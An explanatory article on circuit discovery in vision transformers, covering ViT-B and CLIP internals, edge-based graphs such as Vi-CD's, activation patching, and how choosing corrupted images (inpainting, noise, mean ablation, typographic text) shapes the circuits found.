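# Circuit discovery in vision transformers

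## What a vision transformer computes and what a circuit is

Circuit discovery is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. In a vision transformer, a type of network that classifies images, researchers pick one behaviour, such as recognising zebras, and look for a small part of the network that produces it. They then switch off everything else and check whether the model still recognises zebras. If it does, the part they kept is a candidate circuit for recognising zebras. Researchers developed most of the method on language models, which have almost the same architecture as vision transformers.

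### One image through ViT-B

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, each represented by a vector. In a language model, the tokens are words or pieces of words. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) followed the original transformer design as closely as they could, but used squares of an image instead of words. Their smallest model, ViT-Base (ViT-B), has 12 layers, 12 attention heads in each layer and 86 million parameters.

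A vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels divides a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one for every pixel and colour channel. The model multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix to get a patch embedding, a vector of 768 entries. It places one more learned vector, the class token, in front of the 196 embeddings. The class token corresponds to no part of the image. The model then adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197 vectors. At the start of training, the position embeddings carry no information about which patches are neighbours, so the model must learn the layout of the image from data.

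The 197 vectors now pass through 12 blocks. Writing $z_{\ell}$ for the whole set of vectors after block $\ell$, each block does two things in turn:

$$z'_{\ell} = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}$$

$$z_{\ell} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_{\ell})) + z'_{\ell}$$

MSA is multi-head self-attention. For each position, every head computes weights over all 197 positions and uses them to add up transformed copies of the vectors there. Heads are the only components that move information between positions. The MLP is a two-layer network that works on each position separately. LN is LayerNorm, which rescales each vector to a standard size before a component processes it.

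After the last block, the model applies LayerNorm to the class token's vector and passes it to a linear layer, the classification head. This layer outputs one logit per class, or 1,000 for a model that classifies ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. The classification head doesn't use the final vectors of the 196 patches, so any information about stripes that affects the prediction must have reached the class token through an attention head.

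Both equations end by adding the old vectors back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the running total the residual stream and pointed out that it is simply the original embedding plus the output of every earlier layer. They also showed that an attention layer, which programmers usually write as one large matrix multiplication, is equal to a sum over its heads. In ViT-B the class token's final vector is therefore a sum of 157 terms (constant biases aside):

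$$z_{12}^{\mathrm{cls}} = z_{0}^{\mathrm{cls}} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{12} a_{\ell,h}^{\mathrm{cls}} + m_{\ell}^{\mathrm{cls}}\right)$$

Here $a_{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_{\ell}$ is the output of that layer's MLP block. Because the terms are added together, an experimenter can change one component's contribution to a later component and leave the others alone. LayerNorm complicates this a little because its scaling depends on the whole sum. Elhage and colleagues left it out of their algebra, but experiments that run the actual model include it.

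In most language models, a token can draw only on the tokens before it, and the prediction comes from the last token. In a vision transformer, attention runs in every direction between patches, and Joseph warns in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* that it can be unclear which way information is flowing. This applies only to flow across the image. Between layers, information flows in one direction, so block 3 can affect block 7 but not the reverse, and this is the order that matters when drawing the model as a graph.

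### Scores from sentences: CLIP

A classification head covers a fixed list of classes. CLIP, which Radford and colleagues introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), has no such list. It consists of an image encoder, which can be a vision transformer, and a text encoder, and both output vectors in the same space. Training brings an image's vector close to the vector of its own caption and pushes it away from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, one puts each class name into a sentence such as "an image of a lion", encodes the sentences, and compares the image vector $f(x)$ with each text vector $t_k$ by cosine similarity:

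$$s_k(x) = \frac{f(x)\cdot t_k}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert t_k\rVert}$$

The sentences are the same for every photograph, so the text encoder has to run only once, and its vectors serve as a classification head. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes the whole classifier as the image encoder, with normalisation, followed by a linear layer whose weights come from text.

For finding circuits, ViT-B's zebra logit and CLIP's zebra score are the same kind of quantity. Each is a single number that depends on the image encoder's final vector, and one can measure how much it moves when some internal part changes. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026), which brought edge-based circuit discovery to vision transformers, takes ViT-B's logits from the classification head and computes those of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, as dot products between image and text embeddings.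 In both models, the behaviour to explain is that the score for zebra stays higher than the scores for competing classes. In CLIP, this also depends on how the sentences are worded, since new wording gives new text vectors.

### Circuits, and how to test one

Żukowska and colleagues represent the model as a directed graph. The nodes are components, and an edge from one node to another represents the first component's contribution to the second's input. A circuit is a subset of those edges. A small invented model illustrates this.

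Suppose the model has two attention heads, A and B, followed by one MLP block, M. The image input feeds A, B, M and the logits. A and B each feed M and the logits, and M feeds the logits. These nine connections are the model's edges. The clean input is a photograph of a zebra, on which the zebra logit exceeds the horse logit by a margin of 10. The corrupted input is the same photograph with the zebra painted out, on which the two logits are equal. An experimenter runs the model on both inputs and stores every component's output. They then rerun the clean input, but use activation patching to replace the output M receives from B with B's output on the corrupted input, leaving everything else unchanged. If the margin drops from 10 to 4, the edge from B to M carries something that the zebra prediction depends on. If the margin stays at 10, the model does not need that edge for the prediction,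 at least on this photograph.

Ablation means switching off a component or an edge, using methods such as patching in the value from a corrupted input or setting the value to zero or an average. Suppose the experimenter keeps three edges, from the input to B, from B to M and from M to the logits, ablates the other six all at once, and finds a margin of 9. The circuit retains 90% of the model's margin, which is a measure of its faithfulness. Its sparsity is three edges out of nine, or a third.

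Formally, a circuit $E_C$ is faithful for a task if $\mathcal{M}(E) - \mathcal{M}(E_C) \le \epsilon$, where $\mathcal{M}$ measures performance, $E$ is the full set of edges and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance that the researcher picks. The full model meets this condition even at zero tolerance but explains nothing, so a faithfulness score is informative only alongside the circuit's size.

Patching a single component can change a model's prediction without revealing a circuit. When Joseph patched the output of head 4 in layer 11 of a vision transformer at the class token, the prediction changed from tabby cat to Border collie. This shows that the head matters for that image, but not which earlier components supply its information. Joseph lists the full cat-and-dog circuit among the field's open problems, along with whether the head has the same effect on other images.

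### From curve detectors to attention heads

The idea of a circuit came from work on vision models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network, which is an older kind of image model that slides small learned filters across the picture. The nodes of their circuits were neurons, or weighted combinations of neurons, and the edges were the weights between neighbouring layers. They could often interpret these weights by eye. For example, a neuron that responds to curves of one orientation gets positive weights from simpler detectors of similarly oriented curves, arranged along the shape of the curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. In later layers, the network has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right. The two pathways inhibit each other over several layers and then feed neurons that respond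 to both directions.

Olah and colleagues also found neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which they call polysemantic. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons make circuits hard to interpret, because when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 relations that researchers cannot examine individually.

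When Elhage and colleagues turned to transformers a year later, they concluded that the approach needed rethinking. Convolutional networks have nothing like an attention head. A transformer component's output also stays in the residual stream, where any later layer can use it, so connections between neighbouring layers show only part of the computation. And most neurons inside MLP blocks were hard to interpret. They therefore studied models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks. This let them make progress on attention heads, but it left out about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

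*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) then showed that heads could explain a behaviour of a real language model, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, like ViT-B. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, it gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56.

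To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards with a technique they call path patching. They took a head's output on a sentence with three unrelated names and substituted it along selected paths only, for instance the direct path from that head to the logits, and watched the logit difference. The circuit they arrived at has three main stages:

- Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred before, and Induction Heads, with the help of Previous Token Heads, supply the same signal by another route.
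- S-Inhibition Heads carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the attention that later heads pay to "John".
- Name Mover Heads attend to the name that remains and copy it to the output.

Including the heads that back up or oppose the Name Movers, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the other heads with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. They left the MLP blocks running throughout, so the result applies only to the attention heads.

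The less favorable results have been as influential as the 87%. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had not been copying the name began to do so. To illustrate the problem, they imagine a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one to succeed. Either circuit alone would be perfectly faithful but would miss half the mechanism. They therefore proposed a second criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike even after the same heads are removed from both. Their circuit met this criterion when they removed heads at random, but when they searched for damaging sets of heads, the gap between the circuit and the model reached 3.09, most of the original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was at least as faithful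 as theirs.

### Why edges, and why so late in vision

The path-by-path search took a lot of manual work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automated the step of removing connections and measuring the effect. Since then, language research has largely kept to its graph, in which attention heads and MLP blocks are nodes and the connections between them are edges. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still use it. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), the reason for working on edges is that they capture how later heads build on what earlier heads have computed.

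Vision researchers kept studying neurons, channels and features. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, for example, starts from a few pictures of a concept and traces how neuron activations depend on one another across layers. Żukowska and colleagues present their method, Vi-CD, as the first to find edge-based circuits in vision transformers. The delay is probably due in part to earlier work on convolutional networks, which had given researchers units they could view as images. A shortage of people and tools also contributed. When releasing Prisma, a software library that brought patching to vision transformers, Joseph described interpretability outside language as lagging behind.

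The corrupted input was the harder obstacle. Swapping the names in a sentence about Mary and John removes the evidence and keeps the sentence grammatical. But a zebra covers dozens of patches, no single token stands for it, and painting it out crudely gives the model an image unlike anything in its training data. The graph was much less of a problem because ViT-B closely resembles GPT-2 small.

Edges show which later components use a head's output. A list of Wang and colleagues' 26 heads would identify the heads that matter, but it would leave out most of the explanation, which is that the S-Inhibition Heads change where the Name Mover Heads attend. Similarly, the output of a head in ViT-B reaches every later layer, but perhaps only two later components use it to recognise zebras. Ablating the head cuts all of its connections together, including any that serve other classes, whereas ablating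 edges can separate them.

Finding an edge does not establish what information travels along it, so Wang and colleagues needed further experiments. To check that the Name Mover Heads copy names, they passed a name's vector through each head's weights and looked at which words scored highest. The name itself was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

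## Turning the model into a graph of heads and MLP blocks

Before searching for a zebra circuit, researchers must decide which parts of the model count as nodes and which connections count as edges. The architecture limits these decisions but doesn't fully determine them. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* lists several options from language research: whole attention heads and MLP blocks, heads with their query, key and value activations separated, individual neurons, or a copy of every node at each token position. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, calls the level of detail a modelling choice. This choice determines which circuits a search can find and what it means to keep 10% of the edges.

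### From a sum to a set of edges

The graph comes from the residual stream. In ViT-B, the attention heads of layer $\ell$ receive the running total of everything computed so far, which one can write out term by term:

$$\mathrm{in}^{\mathrm{attn}}_{\ell} = z_0 + \sum_{k<\ell}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{12} a_{k,h} + m_k\right)$$

The MLP block of the same layer runs after the heads, so its input has twelve more terms:

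$$\mathrm{in}^{\mathrm{mlp}}_{\ell} = \mathrm{in}^{\mathrm{attn}}_{\ell} + \sum_{h=1}^{12} a_{\ell,h}$$

Each term in the sum is either the output of one earlier component or the embedded image $z_0$, so each can be an edge. LayerNorm acts on the whole sum, so it belongs to the receiving node.

To run the model with only some of its edges, an experimenter chooses a version of each term. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the input to a node $v$ as

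$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_{(u,v)} \left(i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u\right)$$

where $i_e$ is 1 if the edge $e$ from $u$ to $v$ is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't, and $z'_u$ is the output of $u$ on the corrupted input. The other symbol, $z_u$, is easy to misread. It is the output of $u$ in the current run, which may differ from its output on the clean image because some of $u$'s own inputs may be corrupted. Take the small invented model with heads A and B and MLP block M, and keep only the edges from the input to B, from B to M and from M to the logits. M then receives B's output alongside corrupted versions of A's output and of the image. Its own output changes accordingly, and the logits receive that changed output. With every edge kept, the formula gives the ordinary clean run, and with none kept it gives the corrupted run.

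The graph has edges between distant layers even though the software that runs the model stores only the running sum of component outputs. A head in layer 2 can affect the MLP block in layer 9 directly, because the head's output is one term in that block's input, or indirectly, through any component in between that uses the head's output. Patching the edge from the head to the MLP block changes only the direct effect.

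### Nine edge types and 2,041 edges

Vi-CD's graph has three kinds of sender (the image input, attention heads and MLP blocks) and three kinds of receiver (attention inputs, MLP blocks and the logits). Every combination occurs, which gives nine edge types. Unusually, Żukowska and colleagues give each layer a single attention-input node, which receives the outputs of all earlier senders and is shared by the layer's twelve heads. The heads still send their outputs separately. This doesn't change what the model computes, but an experimenter can no longer withhold a sender's output from one head while passing it to another in the same layer.

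The size of this graph is a matter of arithmetic. The attention input of layer $\ell$ has one edge from the image and 13 from each earlier layer (twelve heads and an MLP block), or $1 + 13(\ell-1)$ in all. The MLP block of layer $\ell$ has $13\ell$. Summed over 12 layers, with the 157 terms that reach the logits added, the edges divide as follows:

| Sender | Into attention inputs | Into MLP blocks | Into logits | Total |
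|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image input | 12 | 12 | 1 | 25 |
| Attention heads | 792 | 936 | 144 | 1,872 |
| MLP blocks | 66 | 66 | 12 | 144 |
| Total | 870 | 1,014 | 157 | 2,041 |

More than 90% of the edges start at an attention head. The edge from the image input to the logits can never matter for a class circuit. The logits are computed from the class token alone, and its initial vector is the same for every photograph, so patching this edge replaces that vector with an identical copy.

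GPT-2 small has the same layout, and Khadka counts 158 nodes in it: 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks, the input and the logits. Yet Hanna and colleagues give it 32,491 edges, about sixteen times as many as Vi-CD's graph has. The whole difference lies in how finely each graph divides the inputs to attention. A head computes a query, a key and a value from its input, and the language graph treats these as three separate receivers for every head. The same arithmetic reproduces the published figure exactly:

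| Receivers for attention in each layer | Edges into attention | Edges into MLP blocks and logits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared node | 870 | 1,171 | 2,041 |
| One per head | 10,440 | 1,171 | 11,611 |
| Query, key and value per head | 31,320 | 1,171 | 32,491 |

Żukowska and colleagues say the shared node reduces the number of edges by "approximately a factor of H", where H is the number of heads in a layer. That is right for the edges into attention, which fall from 10,440 to 870. The whole graph shrinks from 11,611 edges to 2,041, a factor of 5.7, which is less than half of H, because the edges into MLP blocks and logits don't change. In a bigger model, the factor would still be only about half of H, since MLP blocks receive about as many edges as the shared attention inputs do. With 24 layers of 16 heads, it would be 7.9.

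The stated reason for simplifying the graph is that an exhaustive search of the full one would be computationally infeasible. But ACDC, the edge-by-edge search that Vi-CD adapts, has already run on the 32,000-edge graph of GPT-2 small. A search at this size therefore looks feasible, though it takes a lot of compute, and the total grows quickly for anyone who wants circuits for many classes.

The difference in counting also affects how sparse a circuit looks. A circuit that keeps every edge into the attention of layer 12 and no others has 144 edges in Vi-CD's graph, or 7% of the total. In the graph with separate queries, keys and values, the same connections are 5,184 edges, or 16%. Żukowska and colleagues avoid this problem in their own comparisons by running every method on the same simplified graph. But percentages of the 2,041 edges in ViT-B are not directly comparable with results from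 language models, such as the 68 edges of GPT-2 small, about 0.2% of the graph, that ACDC kept for the task of completing a span of years.

### Which head, and by which route

A search on Vi-CD's graph might keep the edge from an MLP block in layer 4 to the attention input of layer 7. That would mean the block's output matters to at least one of the twelve heads in layer 7, but the edge doesn't identify which ones.

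Vi-CD's graph has a single edge from an MLP block to an attention head, which doesn't show whether the signal enters through the head's query, key or value. These are three different mechanisms. The weight that one position gives to another depends on how well the first position's query matches the second position's key, and the head then moves the second position's value to the first. Suppose the MLP block has marked certain patches as striped. If the mark enters a head in layer 7 through the value, the head can copy it to the class token. If it enters through the key, it changes how much attention those patches receive, while the information the head moves may be about something else, such as the shape of a leg. A signal already at the class token can enter through the query and change which patches the class token draws on.

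In GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying indirect objects, the S-Inhibition Heads steer the attention of the Name Mover Heads with a signal at the end of the sentence. The Name Mover Heads attend from that position, so the signal must act through their queries. A graph that used one shared input for query, key and value would still have edges from the S-Inhibition Heads to the attention of later layers, but one could easily conclude from them that the later heads copy what they receive.

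Some of the lost detail can be recovered because the heads remain separate senders. In the small model with A, B and M, sharing the attention input merges the edges from the input to A and from the input to B, so the graph has eight edges instead of nine. B can no longer receive the clean image unless A does too. But A's two outgoing edges can still be cut, and then A has no effect, so the merged edge must have been kept for B. The same reasoning works in ViT-B for any layer in which only one head keeps its outgoing edges. When several heads keep theirs, the graph doesn't show which of them the incoming edge was kept for.

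Shared edges can also hide effects that cancel, because patching one measures its effect through all twelve heads together. If the signal raises the zebra logit through one head and lowers it by as much through another, the measured effect is close to zero and the search discards the edge, although a finer graph would have kept the separate edges to both heads. One could reduce the ambiguity after the search by splitting only the surviving edges. Each surviving edge into attention stands for 36 finer ones, so a circuit with 100 of them would need 3,600 further tests, far fewer than the whole fine graph requires.

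### One edge for every position

Each edge in this graph also covers every token position. A head in layer 4, for example, contributes 197 vectors to the MLP block in layer 9, one per position, and the edge includes all of them or none. The size of the graph therefore doesn't depend on the number of positions. ViT-B and OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 have graphs of the same size, even though the OpenCLIP model uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels and has only 50 positions.

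Most automatic methods for language models make the same simplification. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured its drawbacks in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. For GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, they used gradients to estimate each edge's effect separately at each position, then compared ways of combining these estimates into one score per edge.

Summing signed scores lets negative effects at some positions cancel a large positive effect at another, so an important edge can drop out of the circuit. Rankings by signed sums and by absolute values differed in 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% when the same method ranked different samples of sentences. Summing can also cause the opposite error, placing an edge with small effects at many positions above an edge with one large effect. Haklay and colleagues tested this by comparing the sum of absolute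 scores with the largest single score, and the top 1% differed by 17.5%, against 3.6% for the control.

Vi-CD patches each edge at all positions in one run and measures the outcome, so it has no separate scores for each position to add up. Opposing effects at different positions can still cancel, because they all feed into the same logit difference. Vi-CD also keeps each selected edge at every position, so an edge needed only at the class token also passes clean information at the 196 patches, where it may do nothing for the zebra prediction.

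Separating the positions requires new kinds of edge. The residual stream connects a component only to later ones at the same position, so Haklay and colleagues add edges within each head, from the key and value at one position to the head's output at another, and from the query at the attending position. In a vision transformer, these edges would run in both directions between positions. With 197 positions, that makes 38,809 ordered pairs per head and about 5.6 million over 144 heads, each pair with a key edge and a value edge. Testing this many edges one at a time is impractical. Haklay and colleagues estimate edge effects with gradients instead.

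Circuits that distinguish between positions were much smaller at the same faithfulness. For completing a span of years in GPT-2 small, they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges than circuits that ignored position. Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted, since a circuit that ignores position has to include each of its edges at every position, but most of those copies were still unnecessary. Circuits for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and for a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B, also reached high faithfulness at smaller sizes.

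Haklay and colleagues combine results from sentences of different lengths by grouping tokens into labelled spans that play the same role in each sentence. For instance, "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both fill a span called the subject. When a language model designed the spans without information about which tokens mattered to GPT-2 small, it put all four digits of the starting year into one span. Small circuits built on that grouping were less faithful than those that separated the first two digits from the last two.

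Photographs always yield the same number of patches, so length is no obstacle, but the 73rd patch may show a zebra's ear in one picture and grass in the next. Labelled spans could in principle follow the parts of the animal. However, the method also requires the spans to come in the same order in every example, and a zebra facing left has its parts in the reverse horizontal order of one facing right. The class token, by contrast, has the same role in every photograph, so splitting each edge into a class-token version and a patch version would need no labelling of the images. By the same arithmetic, this would raise Vi-CD's 2,041 edges only to 3,925, just under double, because the edges into the logits already concern the class token alone. The split would distinguish components that work on the patches from those that work on what the class token has already collected.

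### A graph of single dimensions and neurons

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, divides a vision transformer far more finely. The model is DeiT-III B/16, which has ViT-B's dimensions but a different training procedure, and the graph has 74,160 nodes. They lie at eight locations in each block:

| Location in a block | Nodes |
|---|---|
| Outputs of the two LayerNorms | 2 × 768 = 1,536 |
| Query, key and value of each head | 3 × 12 = 36 |
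| Attention output | 768 |
| Hidden units of the MLP | 3,072 |
| MLP output | 768 |
| Total per block | 6,180 |

This graph has 74,160 nodes, 6,180 in each of the twelve transformer blocks. Half of them are individual MLP neurons, which Vi-CD treats as one block per layer. Queries, keys and values also have separate nodes, so the graph can show that a head's key matters but its value does not.

In other respects, Zhang's graph is coarser than Vi-CD's. Zhang selects nodes rather than edges, so a node in the circuit is available to everything downstream. Positions are still merged, since each node is in or out of the circuit for all tokens and all images. Only the replacement value depends on position, because a node outside the circuit is set to its average activation at each token position.

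Finer units are also not always easier to interpret. A neuron is a natural unit because the model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, but it does nothing comparable to individual entries of the residual stream. Zhang also makes this distinction and measures circuit size a second time using only attention heads and MLP neurons. The average class circuit in the unpruned model contains 15.0% of all nodes but only 7.3% of the heads and neurons.

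## Choosing the images that switch a behaviour off

Patching replaces a component's output on one image with its output on another, so it can only detect what differs between the two. If a head in ViT-B produces the same vector for both images, swapping them changes nothing, and the head looks irrelevant however much the prediction depends on it. The choice of corrupted image therefore limits which components the search can find. Comparing a zebra with an empty field can return different edges from comparing a zebra with a horse, even in the same model.

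In language, one substitution is often enough to switch a behaviour off. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, change "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in", which is just as ordinary but changes the right answer from Paris to Rome. But in an image, an object's patches are correlated, so covering a zebra's head leaves stripes on its flank that still identify it. A good corrupted image has to remove all of this evidence and still look like a photograph.

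### Cutting the object out

Vi-CD takes its image pairs from ForAug. Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) built this dataset to train classifiers on objects pasted onto new backgrounds, which requires backgrounds with the original object removed.

Their pipeline starts with Grounded SAM, a segmentation model that takes a text prompt. The prompt contains the class name and a broader category, such as "sorrel" and "horse". Repeating the step with still broader categories gives up to three candidate masks per image. For each mask, an object-removal model (LaMa or Attentive Eraser) fills the hole with plausible surroundings. Six pretrained classifiers then help choose between the candidates, using the score

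$$\log \bar p_{\mathrm{fg}} + \log\left(1-\bar p_{\mathrm{bg}}\right) + 2\log\left(1-\left|\frac{\mathrm{size(fg)}}{\mathrm{size(bg)}}-0.1\right|\right)$$

Here $\bar p_{\mathrm{fg}}$ is the average probability the classifiers assign to the correct class when shown only the cut-out object on grey, and $\bar p_{\mathrm{bg}}$ is the same average for the inpainted background. The last term discourages large masks. Nauen and colleagues keep the candidate with the highest score, then discard the 10% of backgrounds that are at least 80% inpainted, because these tend to look synthetic.

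The score is a compromise, and it can favour a background that the classifiers still score as a possible zebra. Suppose two masks both give $\bar p_{\mathrm{fg}} = 0.9$. The tighter mask has a size ratio of 0.3, and the classifiers' confidence that its background shows a zebra is 30%. The wider mask has a ratio of 0.5 and a background confidence of 5%. The score favours the tighter mask, at −0.91 against −1.18. That may be sensible for training data, but the wider mask would probably be better for circuit discovery.

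For each class circuit, Żukowska and colleagues use 128 images, keeping only those that the model classifies correctly before any patching.

### A zebra on grassland

Both images in such a pair contain the same grass. Suppose the zebra logit in a clean photograph exceeds the next-highest logit by 10, with the stripes contributing 6 of this margin and the grass 4. (Real contributions don't add up so neatly.) In the inpainted image, only the grass's contribution of 4 remains.

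Ablating every edge that carries only information about grass leaves the margin at 10, because each edge has the same value on the corrupted image as on the clean one. The search therefore discards these edges and returns a circuit of stripe edges, which appears to account for the whole prediction. If the corrupted image were a photograph of a harbour, the same circuit would score only 6, because the ablated edges would no longer carry any information about grass.

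Żukowska and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it steers the search towards the object and away from background correlations. That helps when studying how the model recognises a zebra's body, but it also means that a model which relies heavily on grass can yield a circuit with no components that detect grass. High faithfulness on inpainted pairs is therefore not evidence that the model ignores the background. A simple check is to report the model's score on the corrupted images. In the example it would be 4, which would show that something other than the zebra supports the prediction.

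In a real transformer, the background does not cancel exactly. The embeddings of patches outside the mask are identical in the two images, but from the first layer onwards each head mixes information from all positions. Removing the zebra changes how a head distributes its attention, so even an output that mostly describes grass changes. Edges that carry background information will show small differences, and the search threshold determines whether they drop out.

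To find the shortcut, one would keep the zebra and change the grass. Nauen and colleagues measure how much a model relies on context by pasting objects onto backgrounds from the same class and onto backgrounds from any class, then comparing the model's accuracy. The same kind of image could be used for patching, with a zebra on grassland as the clean input and the same zebra in a harbour as the corrupted one. The zebra should stay in the same position, because moving it would introduce a second difference that can also affect accuracy. When Nauen and colleagues moved a scaled-down object around a three-by-three grid, the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ViT-B was on average 23.2% lower in the outer cells than in the centre.

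### Leftover zebra and artificial grass

Inpainting can fail by leaving some of the object behind. If the corrupted image still shows a hoof, or a second zebra that the segmentation missed, components that respond to zebras will stay partly active. This shrinks the difference between the two runs, so some edges that belong in the circuit may fall below the threshold.

Nauen and colleagues report two measures of mask quality on ImageNet's validation images. On average, 91.0% of a mask's area lies inside the human-drawn box around the object, and the box around the mask has an intersection over union of 76.1% with the human-drawn box. A mask covering only half of the zebra could still score 100% on the first measure. The second measure is lower both for masks that are too small and for masks that are too large, so neither gives the share of the object left in the background.

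A training experiment by Nauen and colleagues gives indirect evidence that inpainting removes most of the original object. A small vision transformer reached 43.0% accuracy on ImageNet when trained on objects pasted onto unaltered photographs, which still contained their own objects, and 68.7% when the backgrounds were inpainted. On a smaller dataset, enlarging the masks hardly affected accuracy, but shrinking them reduced it, probably because the cut-outs lost parts of the object. For patching, a mask that is slightly too large is safer than one that is too small, because anything the mask misses stays in the background image. A larger mask also removes some of the grass, which then counts as a difference between the two images.

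Inpainting can also add evidence, such as a blurred or repetitive texture where the zebra was. An edge that responds to this texture may end up in the circuit if it affects the zebra logit. Żukowska and colleagues say their procedure minimises such artefacts, which is plausible, but they didn't compare it with other kinds of corruption. Their ablation study compares two criteria for removing edges. Even when ForAug's six classifiers find no zebra in an image, another model such as OpenCLIP might. Researchers could guard against this by keeping only pairs where the zebra score of the model under study drops sharply.

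### Other ways to remove the zebra

The alternatives to inpainting remove more or less of the photograph, so their circuits can contain different things.

| Replacement | What it shares with the zebra photograph | What surviving edges may carry |
|---|---|---|
| Same scene, zebra inpainted | Grass, light, layout | The zebra, and traces of inpainting |
| A horse on grass | A similar setting, a four-legged animal | What distinguishes a zebra from a horse |
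| Noise on every patch | Almost nothing visual | Any visual information |
| Average activation over many images | What is typical of all images | Whatever is unusual here, including grass |
| An unrelated photograph | Whatever the two happen to share | Zebra, grass and other differences |

In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) developed the matched image as a counterpart to swapping a word. One of their datasets has labelled photographs that differ in a single element, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. The corrupted image is a real photograph with its own right answer, so the experimenter knows which two scores to compare. But the photographs show different scenes, so the grass will not match patch for patch, though Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that image encoders tolerate small changes of context. They also tried editing one property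 of an image with the image generator Stable Diffusion. This keeps more of the scene but can introduce faults such as extra fingers.

A matched pair also cancels out evidence that both images share. If a zebra is contrasted with a horse, components that detect legs or a mane may show little difference and be left out of the circuit. The resulting circuit would tell zebras from horses, which is a narrower task than recognising a zebra.

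Gaussian noise can switch a behaviour off without a second photograph. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) added noise to all the visual tokens of five models that answer questions about images. The noise was three times the tokens' normal standard deviation, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then restored one attention or MLP block at a time, using 1,000 questions per model about whether an object was present. A block that restores the right answer carries some visual information that matters, but because the noise destroyed all the visual information, the experiment can't show whether the block carries information about the object or its surroundings.

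Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with an average, rather than with its value on a corrupted image. For each model, Zhang computes the averages once from the full validation set and uses them for every circuit. Circuits for zebras and revolvers therefore have the same baseline, whereas inpainting gives each class its own set of backgrounds. Grassland is not typical of all images, so a component that detects grass can matter under mean ablation. However, the average may be unlike any activation the model produces. If a head is strongly active on some images and inactive on the rest, its average is a half-active state that may never occur.

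Resample ablation, which takes activations from an unrelated image, avoids that problem for each individual component. The combination can still be odd, because a later layer may receive zebra information from one head and harbour information from another. The result also depends on which image is drawn, so it is better to repeat the test with many images. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns that the choice between zero, mean and resample ablation can change the circuit a search finds.

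### When the image with text is the clean one

In a typographic attack, someone adds a word to a photograph and CLIP classifies the image by the word instead of the object. To find the circuit behind this error, Żukowska and colleagues reverse the usual pairing. The photograph with the word counts as clean, because it elicits the behaviour they want to explain, and the original photograph counts as corrupted. "Clean" here means only that the behaviour is present. (When they describe the data for correcting the error, they use the two labels the other way round.)

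This contrast is easier to build than one for zebras because the experimenter adds the text and already has the original image, so there is no need for segmentation or inpainting. Since both images show the same object, much of the evidence for the correct class cancels, and the search tends to select edges that carry the effect of the word.

An image pair is useful only if the attack works. With text around the image border, "orange" became OpenCLIP's top prediction 83.2% of the time, while "projectile" never did. When the attack fails, there is no behaviour to explain by patching, so Żukowska and colleagues extracted circuits for only 13 effective words.

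### How much the choice changes the result

The most careful comparison used a language model, GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda tested noise against token replacement on 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect of restoring layers peaked clearly around layer 16, and the peak was two to five times as high as with replacement. A researcher who used only noise would therefore have had much stronger evidence that the model stores facts in those layers.

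They also looked for the known heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying indirect objects, averaging over 500 prompts. When they measured the effect on the probability of the correct name, replacement detected three of the four S-Inhibition Heads and neither Duplicate Token Head, while noise detected two S-Inhibition Heads and one Duplicate Token Head. The results also depended on which words were corrupted. Corrupting the second mention of "John" missed most of the Name Mover Heads, but corrupting the first mention together with "Mary" revealed all three with almost every technique.

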